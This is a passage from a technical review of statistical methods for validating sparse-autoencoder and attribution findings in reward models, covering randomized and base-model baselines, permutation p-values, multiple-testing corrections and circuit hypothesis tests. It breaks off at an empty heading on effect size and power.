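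The test should also randomize layers in more than one order. Hedström and colleagues found that resetting a single layer at either end of the network reduced ImageNet accuracy to chance, but the maps changed more when randomization started at the bottom. Guided Backprop, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization, looked much more sensitive to bottom-up randomization. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports top-down, bottom-up and single-layer randomization for a new attribution method. The original structure disappeared after the first layer was reset in both directions, which is more convincing than either result alone.

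Randomizing a reward model from the top down starts with the reward head, which leaves every activation unchanged. Randomizing from the bottom up changes the hidden states the SAE was trained on, so the researcher has to train a new SAE, whose features have no fixed counterparts in the old one. The comparison then has to use a summary, such as the largest share of the margin.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting attributions, describes passing each of the 2018 tests as necessary but not sufficient. *SAFER*'s difference score fails at the first step because it ignores the reward head. As an explanation of the reward, it is equivalent to an edge detector. The contribution f_i (w_r · d_i) passes almost automatically because w_r is part of the formula. It would also pass with a dictionary of random directions, so passing is no evidence that the features mean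 anything.

### Testing a method and testing a finding

Adebayo and colleagues test whether a method's output generally depends on the weights or the labels, and a method that fails is unsuitable for explaining either. The frozen SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained also test a method as a whole. But the claim that a politeness feature raises the reward is a single finding, so it needs a null distribution for its own test statistic.

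*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses randomization to test a single finding, computing a p-value from many randomized versions of the model. It suggests several ways to randomize, including resetting all the weights, resetting one block, rotating the hidden states at random and using partly trained checkpoints.

The two kinds of test can disagree. Suppose a researcher compares a real reward head with 200 random heads, and the random heads' signed attribution lists have an average correlation of 0.01 with the real head's list, so the method passes. If the top feature under 70 of the random heads contributes at least as much to the margin as the real head's top feature does, the p-value is about 0.35 and the finding still fails.

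The method can also appear to fail if the researcher ignores signs, because the real and random lists may have a correlation of 0.9 just from sharing the same activations. Even then, a politeness feature chosen in advance could contribute more under the real head than under any of the 200 random heads, giving a p-value of about 0.005.

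## Untrained, partly randomized and base models

If a politeness feature beats 200 random reward heads, its score depends on this particular head, but the link between the feature and the reward could have come from preference training or from the base model's pretraining on ordinary text. The transformer architecture might even produce a similar link before any training, by mixing the vectors of the words in a response. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher can put a less trained network under the head and repeat the attribution.

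### A ladder of comparison models

| Comparison model | What it keeps | What follows if the feature beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained: all weights random | The architecture and the text | The link needs some kind of training |
| Random blocks: trained token embeddings, random attention and feed-forward blocks | Also what training taught about single words | The link needs processing that the blocks learned |
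| Base model with a new reward head | Everything learned before preference training | Preference training strengthened the link |
| Reward model trained on shuffled preferences | The base model, the response texts and the amount of training | The human choices strengthened the link, not just further training |

Neither the base model nor a randomized network has its own reward head, so the researcher stores each network's hidden states and fits a new head to real preference pairs with one logistic regression per network. The reward model needs a refitted head too, because otherwise a difference in fitting procedure could be mistaken for a difference between networks. As with sign flips, the pairs should be held out from the reward model's training. Dividing each contribution by the standard deviation of its network's margins puts the networks on one scale.

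Suppose that, on this scale, politeness contributes 0.02 to the average margin in the untrained network, 0.10 with random blocks, 0.40 in the base model and 0.45 in the reward model. A comparison with only the untrained network would correctly show that training made the contribution more than 20 times as large, but preference training accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.45.

An untrained network can still carry useful information. With random weights, attention usually spreads fairly evenly over the earlier tokens, so the final hidden state is roughly an average of the vectors for the words in the response. A head fitted to such averages works much like a classifier on word counts. In the study of reasoning texts described earlier, word counts alone separated good held-out texts from bad ones with an AUC of 0.75. So a feature for apologetic words might well contribute to the margin even in an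 untrained network.

No published study appears to have run the whole ladder on a reward model. The evidence on random weights comes from ordinary language models.

### SAEs on transformers with random weights

Heap and colleagues tested how much of an SAE's apparent success survives without training. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained most of their SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text, with 64 features per coordinate of the hidden state and 32 features active at a time. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

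- the weights that the model had before its first training step;
- Gaussian noise in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix;
- the same noise, but with the trained token embeddings and output layer left in place;
- the trained weights, but with fresh noise in place of a token's vector every time the token appears.

The last version is a control that should fail, because the word "dog" has a different vector at each occurrence and no feature can therefore respond to it consistently.

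The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write a label for each. They scored most labels by "fuzzing", in which a language model uses the label to tell examples where the tokens that activate the feature are marked from examples where the wrong tokens are marked. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlap, while those for the noise control are near chance. In many settings, the SAEs also reconstructed the randomized networks' hidden states about as well as the trained network's.

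The gap in label scores was wider in small models. This fits an earlier result for one-layer transformers, where such scores did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Increasing the SAEs' training data to a billion tokens did not change the results in the two models where the researchers tried it. For Pythia-1b, even deliberately poor SAEs, with two features per coordinate and four active at a time, got similar label scores, although they reconstructed the hidden states much worse.

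The sample features suggest why. One feature from an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter network fires on the word "trainers". Its top three examples are about trainers at a tennis club, task trainers used in medical simulation, and Asics shoes. The feature has no access to the word's meaning, but it is easy to label as "fires on the word trainers". In the trained model, a feature from layer 8 fires on "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development bodies, which requires using at least some context.

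Heap and colleagues found that a measure of this difference separated the networks better than the label scores did. For each feature, they computed the share p_t of its total activation that falls on each distinct token t, over its top examples, and then the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, while one that spreads its activation evenly over eight different tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomized models, it tended to stay low, and their higher-entropy features had worse labels. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and accurate labels.

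Heap and colleagues offer entropy as a rough proxy for abstractness, but it needs adapting for a reward model. Many reward models read the hidden state at an end marker that is the same for every response, so every feature there would have zero entropy. A reasonable substitute is to predict the feature's activation from the response's word counts. If the prediction is nearly perfect, a good label is no evidence that the feature involves anything beyond vocabulary.

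Part of the explanation may lie in the text itself. Suppose that token vectors are sums of a few directions from a large set, x = Dz + noise, where z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed, but the same sparse z generates the result, and an SAE can look for it. In toy experiments, random networks with a non-linear layer seemed to make their inputs even sparser. The researchers leave open which effect dominates in real transformers.

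Networks with matched noise resembled the trained model more closely than networks with their original starting weights did, probably because training changes the scale of the weights considerably. Matched noise is therefore the better null for a reward model, because it keeps the scale of the trained weights but destroys their arrangement.

### Probes on randomized BERT and Pythia

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same comparison to single findings, using 100 randomized networks for each. In the sentiment experiment, the researchers averaged BERT's hidden states over each of 1,000 film-review sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict whether the review was positive. The probes did much better than chance at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for BERT with random weights, although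 the later layers showed a clear upward trend.

Each probe had about 900 training sentences for 768 coordinates, so the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage. Even so, a comparison with guessing alone would have supported a confident claim that BERT represents sentiment at every layer.

A second set of probes predicted each word's part of speech, using 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only there was it significantly higher than in the randomized networks. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. A probe can learn from the token vectors alone that "the" is an article, and this information survives a pass through random layers. Comparing the probe with a random network, rather than with guessing, excludes what was already in the input and leaves only what training added.

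The same warning applies to reward attribution. A reward model may still reward apologies even if its apology feature does no better than the counterpart in a network with random blocks. That result means only that the words of the apology are enough to produce the feature's contribution.

In the last experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's hidden states for their names. The trained token embeddings alone gave an R², the share of variance explained, of about 0.45. Passing them through random blocks lowered R² to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random-block networks, which the researchers take as confirmation that the model learns to encode spatial information beyond what is in the embeddings.

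That conclusion needs a stricter comparison. A network whose blocks passed the embeddings along unchanged would still have an R² of 0.45, comfortably above 0.38, since the figures imply that the random networks differ very little from one another. Random blocks lack learned processing and also add noise to the embeddings, so the embeddings alone are a harder baseline. The equivalent for a reward model is to average the token embeddings of each response, fit a reward head to the averages and compare the results with the full network's.

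The paper also suggests rotating the hidden states at random, which is much cheaper than running new networks. In a reward model this adds little. If Q is a random rotation applied just before the head, then

w_r · (Qh) = (Qᵀw_r) · h

so the rotation is equivalent to a random head of the same length. If the researcher refits the SAE and the head after rotating, both simply rotate along with the hidden states and the null destroys nothing.

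### How much the base model already contains

The base model is the most precise baseline for claims about what the reward model learned from preference training, because the two differ only in that training. An untrained network also lacks grammar, word meanings and knowledge of the world, so almost any feature that depends on meaning should beat an untrained baseline, whatever the annotators preferred.

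Frozen models already contain some information about preferences. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) trains small probes on a frozen 2.6-billion-parameter model to tell which of two replies a person preferred. A linear probe was right 61.5% of the time and a small non-linear network 64.9%. An earlier version of the paper reported up to 95.2%, but the current version corrects the evaluation and withdraws those figures. For models that process images and text, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) concludes that a linear head on frozen hidden states is enough for strong reward modelling, though heads with similar benchmark scores can have different strengths.

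Preference training does not always make it easier for linear probes to distinguish chosen from rejected responses. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three chat models with six preference methods and fitted linear probes to the difference between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses. KTO and GRPO improved the probes' accuracy over the starting model. PPO and SimPO did not, and DPO and ORPO reduced it in two of the three model families. Training a reward model probably has a larger effect than training these response-generating models, because it directly optimizes the separation. But probes could already separate chosen from rejected responses in the starting models.

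The best evidence from reward models comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). They had ten public reward models score single words as answers to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher than models built on Meta's Llama did, and ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", lower. The underlying Gemma and Llama language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

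Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Larger datasets helped. About 100,000 preference pairs were enough to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not to close the gap with reward models built on a third family, Qwen. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differed strikingly, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's language abilities.

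The study measured rewards for words rather than features, and mostly for one-word answers, but it shows how an attribution can be correct while its interpretation is wrong. A feature for love and friendship might have a large, real effect on the reward of a Gemma-based model. It would then be correct to say that the reward model favours warmth, but it might be wrong to infer that the annotators did. A feature that fails to beat the base model is therefore not spurious, but the researcher can't claim that preference training created the link.

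The "base model" has often already been trained on preference data. Christian and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which developers commonly train using such data. Comparing a reward model with its instruction-tuned starting point therefore tests only the effect of the latest round of training. To support a claim about preference training in general, researchers also need to compare it with the original pretrained model. Christian and colleagues found the leanings there too.

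### Training the whole model on shuffled preferences

A reward model has only one base model, so comparing the two gives a single number, not a null distribution. Resampling the preference pairs shows how much the difference between the base model and the reward model depends on the choice of pairs, but not how much a contribution would change after any training of the same length, including training on meaningless labels.

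Training on noise can change a model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with random rewards to measure how much a language model improves when the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Checkpoints of the same model responded differently, from dormant to what the paper calls autodidactic. The paper studies models that generate answers, but training a reward model on shuffled labels also adjusts its backbone to many thousands of responses.

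The researcher can get the missing distribution by training whole models on shuffled preferences. To test what training did to the backbone, the researcher replaces their heads with new ones fitted to real preferences, as for the other networks. In the earlier example, the contribution of politeness rose from 0.40 in the base model to 0.45 in the reward model. If it averages 0.38 across 20 shuffled models, with a standard deviation of 0.04, the reward model is 1.75 standard deviations above that average, which is weak evidence that the human choices strengthened the link.

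If the shuffled models keep their own heads, the test is much easier to pass, because those heads learned nothing about real preferences. It then tests more broadly whether the human choices mattered at all. Shuffling the labels for the head alone tests almost the same thing with a tiny fraction of the compute, so full training runs are worthwhile mainly when the claim is about the backbone.

### Refitting the dictionary moves the features

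So far, we have assumed in this example that each network has a politeness feature to compare. But a new network may need a new SAE, as with bottom-up randomization.

Matching features is hardest between networks with different starting weights. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that independently trained transformers compute the same function in coordinates that differ by an essentially random rotation, so two features with the same role would have a cosine near zero. Fitting the best rotation between their hidden states on one batch of text lets a dictionary carry over from one network to the other. No rotation can do that for an untrained network, because it does not compute the same function. Comparisons with untrained networks are therefore limited to summaries of the whole dictionary.

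A reward model starts from the base model's weights, so its coordinates stay close enough to the base model's for a direct comparison. The simplest approach is to train one SAE on the base model and apply it unchanged to both models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does this so that any change in the features must come from the model rather than the SAE.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows how large such changes can be. With a fixed SAE, the overlap between the features active before and after training fell from 1.0 to 0.716. Overlap here is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either. If it was measured per token, with 32 features active each time, about 27 of the 32 stayed the same. Features changed most near the output, where a reward head takes its input. But the SAE left more than half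 of the variance unexplained throughout, so the comparison missed much of the hidden state.

A frozen SAE can also miss directions that preference training creates. The base model's dictionary has no feature for a new direction, so the direction's effect ends up in the reconstruction error or spread over other features. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Drift* that SAEs from base models transfer well to chat models, and argue that fine-tuning repurposes existing features. If this holds for reward models, the risk is modest. An auditor can check by computing how much of the margin passes through the reconstruction error in each model. If the amount is much larger in the reward model, the frozen dictionary is missing something that the head uses.

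The alternative is to refit the SAE, usually by continuing its training on the new model's hidden states instead of starting from scratch. This takes little compute. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, a base-model SAE trained further on 5 million chat activations roughly matched one trained from scratch on 800 million. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) also continues an SAE's training in this way to follow features as the model trains.

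Refitting an SAE moves its features even if the model has not changed. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* is a set of data and SAEs built to measure this effect. Its creators fine-tuned a small language model on school mathematics and refitted an SAE at each checkpoint. For the null step, they refitted the original SAE with the same recipe on the frozen base model, so that any movement came from the refitting. At layer 18, one type of SAE has a share of 95.1%, or 91.3% after a correction for features that had stopped changing. This share is presumably the part of the apparent drift that refitting alone reproduces, as the title of the accompanying paper, *Retraining Is the Confound*, implies. If so, less than a tenth of the drift could be due to fine-tuning.

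The exact share may not hold for other models, because the null step was repeated with 12 random seeds per layer but the fine-tuning was run only once. The control is still easy to use elsewhere. A researcher who refits an SAE from the base model to the reward model should also refit it from the base model to itself several times, and record how much each feature's contribution to the margin changes. A gain of 0.05 for politeness in the reward model is unremarkable if politeness commonly moves by 0.04 in the null steps.

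Stage-wise diffing, a related method published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, refits the dictionary separately on the new data and on the new model to distinguish features that changed because of the text from those that changed because of the model. For preference pairs, every SAE in the comparison should therefore be given the same responses.

Starting each SAE from a new random seed makes features even harder to compare, because many have no counterpart in the other SAEs, as in the image networks that Li studied. Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar finding by Paulo and Belrose. They also cite later work in which the features that did not recur across seeds carried little information and clustered in subspaces that did recur. A group of related features may therefore be comparable across SAEs even when the individual features are not.

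The gap between reconstruction and reproducibility seen with small training sets also appears during training. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It ended at a cosine of 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries in the same 128 dimensions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* likewise reports SAEs that seemed to have converged while their similarity across seeds was within 1.5% of the random level. Sinha and colleagues compared features using SAEs that they describe training on only 200,000 tokens, so by this standard their SAEs deserve less trust than their probes.

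A crosscoder, which is a single dictionary trained on both models at once, avoids the matching problem. It gives each feature one direction in each model, and a feature looks specific to one model if its direction is long only in that model. Fujisawa and Kondo tested such features in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, using a language model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. When both sides received identical hidden states from the base model, none of 12 crosscoders found any model-specific features. When the two sides received different halves of the base model's data, the crosscoders found 50 to 200 times as many model-specific features as in the real before-and-after comparison, and these features were about as stable across seeds.

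The features from the real comparison were stable too. Fujisawa and Kondo removed them on 100 problems, but the effect on the fine-tuned behaviour was not detectably more specific than the effect of removing random features of matched size. Stability across seeds rules out an accident of SAE training, but a feature can be stable and specific to the reward model without having any particular effect on the reward.

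## Computing significance across thousands of features

A null baseline gives each feature a set of scores to compare with its real score, and it is easy to compute a p-value from that comparison. But a significance threshold suited to a single test produces hundreds of false positives when applied to a dictionary of thousands of features.

### Counting the real score as a draw

Suppose a researcher runs B null draws, and in b of them the feature scores at least as high as it really did. The p-value is

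p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

In the earlier example, 6 of 200 null runs matched the real result, so p is 7/201, or 0.035.

The formula (b + 1)/(B + 1) includes the ones because the real score counts as a draw too. If the feature has no link to the reward, its real score comes from the same distribution as the B null scores and is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks, so it lands among the top b + 1 with probability (b + 1)/(B + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) notes that the formula is simply a proportion of the draws when they include the unshuffled data.

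Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, work out how much the false positive rate rises when the p-value is computed as b/B instead of (b+1)/(B+1), where B is the number of null draws and b is the number that score at least as high as the feature. With B = 20, b/B is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1. Under the null, those are two of 21 equally likely values of b, so a test meant to give 5% false positives gives 9.5%. With (b+1)/(B+1), the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and a feature passes only if it beats all 20 draws.

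If the p-value is simply the share of permutations with a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, it can also be exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing can fix that. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene differs between the groups, about 30 genes get a p-value of zero, and they stay significant however strict the threshold.

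### Too many tests for a 5% threshold

If none of 16,384 features has any link to the reward, testing each at the 5% level gives about 819 false positives. The same kind of uncorrected testing made a dead salmon appear to show brain activity in an fMRI scan.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. With B null draws, p cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), so a feature needs about 330,000 draws to have any chance of passing. That is feasible for label flips on stored activations, which require only multiplication, but infeasible if every draw requires training a new SAE or reward model.

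The Bonferroni correction is valid however the features are correlated, but it treats nearly identical features as separate tests. Hinrichs, Ithapu and colleagues (2015) warn in *Speeding up Permutation Testing in Neuroimaging* that ignoring such dependence can greatly reduce a study's ability to detect real effects.

### Comparing with the largest null score

A method that needs less computation scores every feature in each null draw, keeps only the largest score, and compares each real feature with these maxima using the same formula. With B = 999, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, whatever the size of the dictionary. A feature passes at the 5% level if fewer than 50 of the 999 maxima reach its score. *PERMUTOOLS* (2024), which describes software for such tests, traces the idea to statistical work from 1993.

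The method controls the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, for brain scans, that a set of tests contains a false positive exactly when its largest null score crosses the threshold. So if the maximum crosses a threshold in 5% of null draws, that threshold gives at least one false positive in 5% of studies.

A threshold based on the maximum score remains valid when features are correlated, provided that each draw applies the same shuffle to the whole dictionary. Suppose the 16,384 features are copies of only 1,000 distinct ones, and scores are in standard deviations. The Bonferroni threshold is still 4.52, but the 5% threshold for the maximum over the 1,000 distinct features is 3.88.

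There is good evidence that permutation works on real data. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* repeatedly split normal mice into two random groups, so any difference detected between the groups was a false positive. One common formula-based correction gave at least one false positive in 62% of comparisons, when the intended rate was 5%. Permutation always kept to the intended rate.

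When some features are related to preference, the guarantee also requires that they not change the null scores of the others. *Selection of a Model of Cerebral Activity for fMRI Group Data Analysis* (2010) calls this condition subset pivotality. Label flips satisfy it if the unrelated features' differences are symmetric around zero. Retraining the head on shuffled preferences may not satisfy it, because removing the real preferences can change how much the weights of unrelated features vary.

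A more common problem is that null scores vary more for some features than for others. In the earlier comparison over 1,000 pairs, a feature that fires on half of all responses had a null standard deviation of 0.022, against 0.0045 for one that fires on 1%. If the dictionary contains thousands of common features, the maximum null score will typically be around 0.1. The rare feature cannot pass that threshold, because it fires on only about 20 of the 2,000 responses, and its average difference would be 0.02 even if people chose all 20.

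*New methods for multiple testing in permutation inference* (2019) describes the same weakness in brain images and a remedy, which is to convert each score to a p-value and record the smallest p-value in each draw. With 999 draws and 16,384 features, the remedy fails because about 16 features per draw reach the lowest possible p-value by chance, and a real feature can at most tie with them.

Dividing each score by the standard deviation of that feature's own null scores needs far fewer draws, but the rarest features still can't reach significance. Under label flips, a feature whose activation differs in only k pairs can score at most √k standard deviations, so it needs at least 21 such pairs to reach 4.52. The researcher can drop features with fewer pairs before testing without biasing the result, because flipping labels never changes which pairs differ in activation.

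Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, applied a maximum-score null to about 32,000 SAE features of a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B. They sampled 100 answers to each of 20 introspective questions and 20 practical requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup. They compared each feature's average activation on introspective answers that used words like "consciousness" with its average on practical answers. Over 200 shuffles, the largest difference across features averaged 1.43. The largest difference in the unshuffled data was 31.55, which no shuffle reached, so p = 1/201.

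The shuffle moved individual answers between the groups, although 100 answers to the same question are far from independent. The gap is so wide that shuffling whole prompts instead would probably not change the conclusion. But this null was easy to beat, because few people would have doubted that some feature distinguishes talk of consciousness from soup recipes.

### Controlling the share of false findings

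A researcher compiling a shortlist of features for further tests may accept a few false entries. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among those reported, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the usual way to limit it. The researcher chooses q, the highest rate they will accept, and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. They then find the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × q/m and report the first k features.

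With ten features and q = 0.05, the limit rises by 0.005 per rank.

| Rank k | p-value | Limit | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.120 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.350 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.600 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.850 | 0.050 | No |

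The fifth feature is the last one whose p-value is within its limit, so the procedure reports the first five features, including the third, whose p-value is above its own limit. Bonferroni would report two features, and uncorrected tests would report six.

This procedure needs many draws for a full dictionary. With B = 999 and 16,384 features, no p-value can be below 0.001, and the limit reaches 0.001 only at rank 328, so the list will either be empty or contain at least 328 features. If only a few features are real, the procedure needs nearly as many draws as Bonferroni.

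Correlations also matter more here than for the maximum. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive dependence, but some features are negatively correlated, with one active when another is not. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version covers every kind of dependence, but its limits are about ten times stricter for a dictionary of this size.

Near-copies create a subtler problem because the procedure counts each one as a separate finding. If an SAE has split one real preference into 50 near-copies and all 50 pass, a 5% rate allows two or three false features to pass as well. A reader who groups the copies will see one true finding and two or three false ones. The maximum is the safer default for claims about individual features.

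### Knockoffs and tests on black-box models

Knockoffs offer another way to limit the false discovery rate. For each feature, the researcher generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features, without looking at the labels. A classifier then gets both the real features and the copies. For feature j, the statistic is

W_j = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its copy|

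For an irrelevant feature, W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones lie above t. The researcher picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and reports the features with W of at least t.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied this to an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The test covered the 512 most active of 32,768 features and selected 129 of them at q = 0.1.

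The 10% guarantee is doubtful because the copies come from a Gaussian distribution, whereas SAE activations are mostly exact zeros. One of the top features fires on 5% of the sentences, but its Gaussian copy is non-zero on every one. A real feature and its copy are therefore not interchangeable, and W may not be equally likely to be positive or negative even for an irrelevant feature. Failing to select a feature also does not show that it is irrelevant, so the test does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious. The paper treats the most negative values of W as signs of misleading features, although under the method's assumptions irrelevant features have negative values about half the time.

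Knockoffs handle correlated features by testing whether each one adds information beyond what all the others provide. If two politeness features are near-copies, neither adds much, and both may fail the test even though people prefer polite responses.

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, point out a further difficulty that arises when the model's own output replaces the human labels. The output is a fixed function of the inputs, so changing any input usually changes it at least slightly, and the hypothesis of no effect is false for every input. In a reward model, every feature with a non-zero coefficient w_r · d_i would count as important.

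One approach is to test whether the output is unusually high compared with the outputs after part of the input is replaced with plausible alternatives. The full test samples many replacements from a model, computes a p-value with one added to both the numerator and denominator, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. A faster version makes one replacement and uses the knockoff threshold.

In simulations targeting a 20% false discovery rate, the actual rate exceeded 20% in only one of 16 settings, where it was 21.2%. The share of important inputs found ranged from 0 to 98%. For the full one-sided test on a neural network, that share fell from 98% with independent inputs to 72% with correlated ones. Burns and colleagues also ran the faster version on a BERT classifier of film reviews, where it selected about 4% of 95,518 words, including "terrible" and "pleased". A similar test would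 suit a reward model, replacing a feature's activation with its activation on comparable responses.

### Testing features on the data that selected them

Even a correct p-value formula gives misleading results if the researcher picks a feature for its high score and then tests it on the same pairs as though it had been chosen in advance. The top score among 16,384 unrelated features is typically about 3.9 standard deviations, which would look highly significant in such a test, but the same feature's score would average zero on new pairs.

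Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of a treatment that leaves the average firing rate of a group of neurons unchanged. When the researchers split the neurons by their activity before the treatment, the quiet ones seem to fire more afterward and the active ones less. Chance alone can produce this, because a neuron that happened to be quiet in the first measurement will usually be closer to average in the next. The silhouette score of 0.79 has the same flaw, because it was computed on the same texts that the features were chosen to separate.

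The practice has distorted published results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2009 study by Vul and colleagues, who traced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour to it. It is also easy to do by accident. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between preliminary plots and preliminary tests, until they lose track of which came first. Interpretability researchers can easily fall into the same habit, since they often browse a feature's top examples long before they settle on a statistic.

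*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes a different kind of circularity, in which a study presents existing knowledge as a new discovery because it never tests the result against a model that includes that knowledge. Rubinov estimates that this affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade. Splitting the data does not solve this problem. If people prefer longer responses, a length feature will pass a significance test on new pairs too, and only a null that keeps the preference for length will show that the result is already explained by it.

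Circular selection has two remedies. One is to choose features on half of the pairs and test them on the other half, keeping all pairs from the same prompt in the same half. The correction then covers only the chosen features. For 20 features, Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.0025, which takes at least 399 null draws. The other remedy is to repeat the selection inside every null draw, which the maximum statistic does automatically. Any choice that depends on the scores, such as which layer to report, must also be repeated inside each draw.

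Repeating the selection usually detects more features than splitting the data. For example, a feature with an expected score of 5 standard deviations on all the pairs passes the repeated-selection threshold of 4.52 about 68% of the time. With a split, the same feature has an expected score of about 3.5 in each half. It has to reach the top 20 in the first half and pass the corrected test in the second, and it does both about 53% of the time.

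The split gives an unbiased estimate of the size of a feature's score. A feature with an expected score of 2 will occasionally exceed 4.52 by luck, and when it does, its score averages 4.8, or 2.4 times the true value. Scoring the feature again on fresh pairs removes this bias, known as the winner's curse.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, combined a data split with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, selecting language-model features on 7,063 prompts and measuring the effects of changing them on 1,755 others. A feature's rank was still a poor guide to its causal effect. For a prompt about the language people speak in Turkey, removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after the main analysis, but across four models, the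 features' statistical association with the output predicted the correct sign of the change for only 17–35% of removals that had any effect, compared with 91–97% for gradient estimates. Correcting for multiple tests makes a claim of a difference more reliable, but it does not show what removing the feature would do.

### How Shi and colleagues tested circuits

The closest precedent concerns circuits, small subnetworks thought to carry out one task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six of them in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Two came from programs compiled into transformers, so their true structure was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained language models: one that continues repeated sequences (induction), one that identifies who receives an object, one that completes year ranges with a later year, and one that fills in variable names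 in code documentation.

Three strict tests compare the circuit with an ideal.

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the remaining network's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter more than an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of cutting a connection in them. They applied Bonferroni across the circuit's connections.

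| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Object recipient | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Code documentation | Fail | Fail | Main text: pass; appendix: fail |

Two looser tests use random circuits as the null. In the sufficiency test, the circuit has to match the full model's behaviour more closely than at least 90% of random circuits do. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, it has to beat at least 96 of them. The recipient and year circuits beat random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model, while the other two beat random circuits with 30% as many.

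The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of equal size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, but the documentation circuit failed when they came from the whole model.

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no significant difference, so a small dataset makes passing easier. The induction circuit passed independence with p = 0.669 on a dataset of 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real failure. Their permutation test does not add one to the numerator and denominator when computing p-values, and one p-value is given as 0.000. For two circuits, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit alone, which they attribute to how they replaced the missing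 activations. The replacement method can distort a null for feature removal in the same way.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this work the closest existing version of the testing it recommends. The sufficiency test would also work well for testing a claim that a group of features explains most of the reward margin. The null would be random groups of the same size and similar firing frequency.

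### Effect size and power

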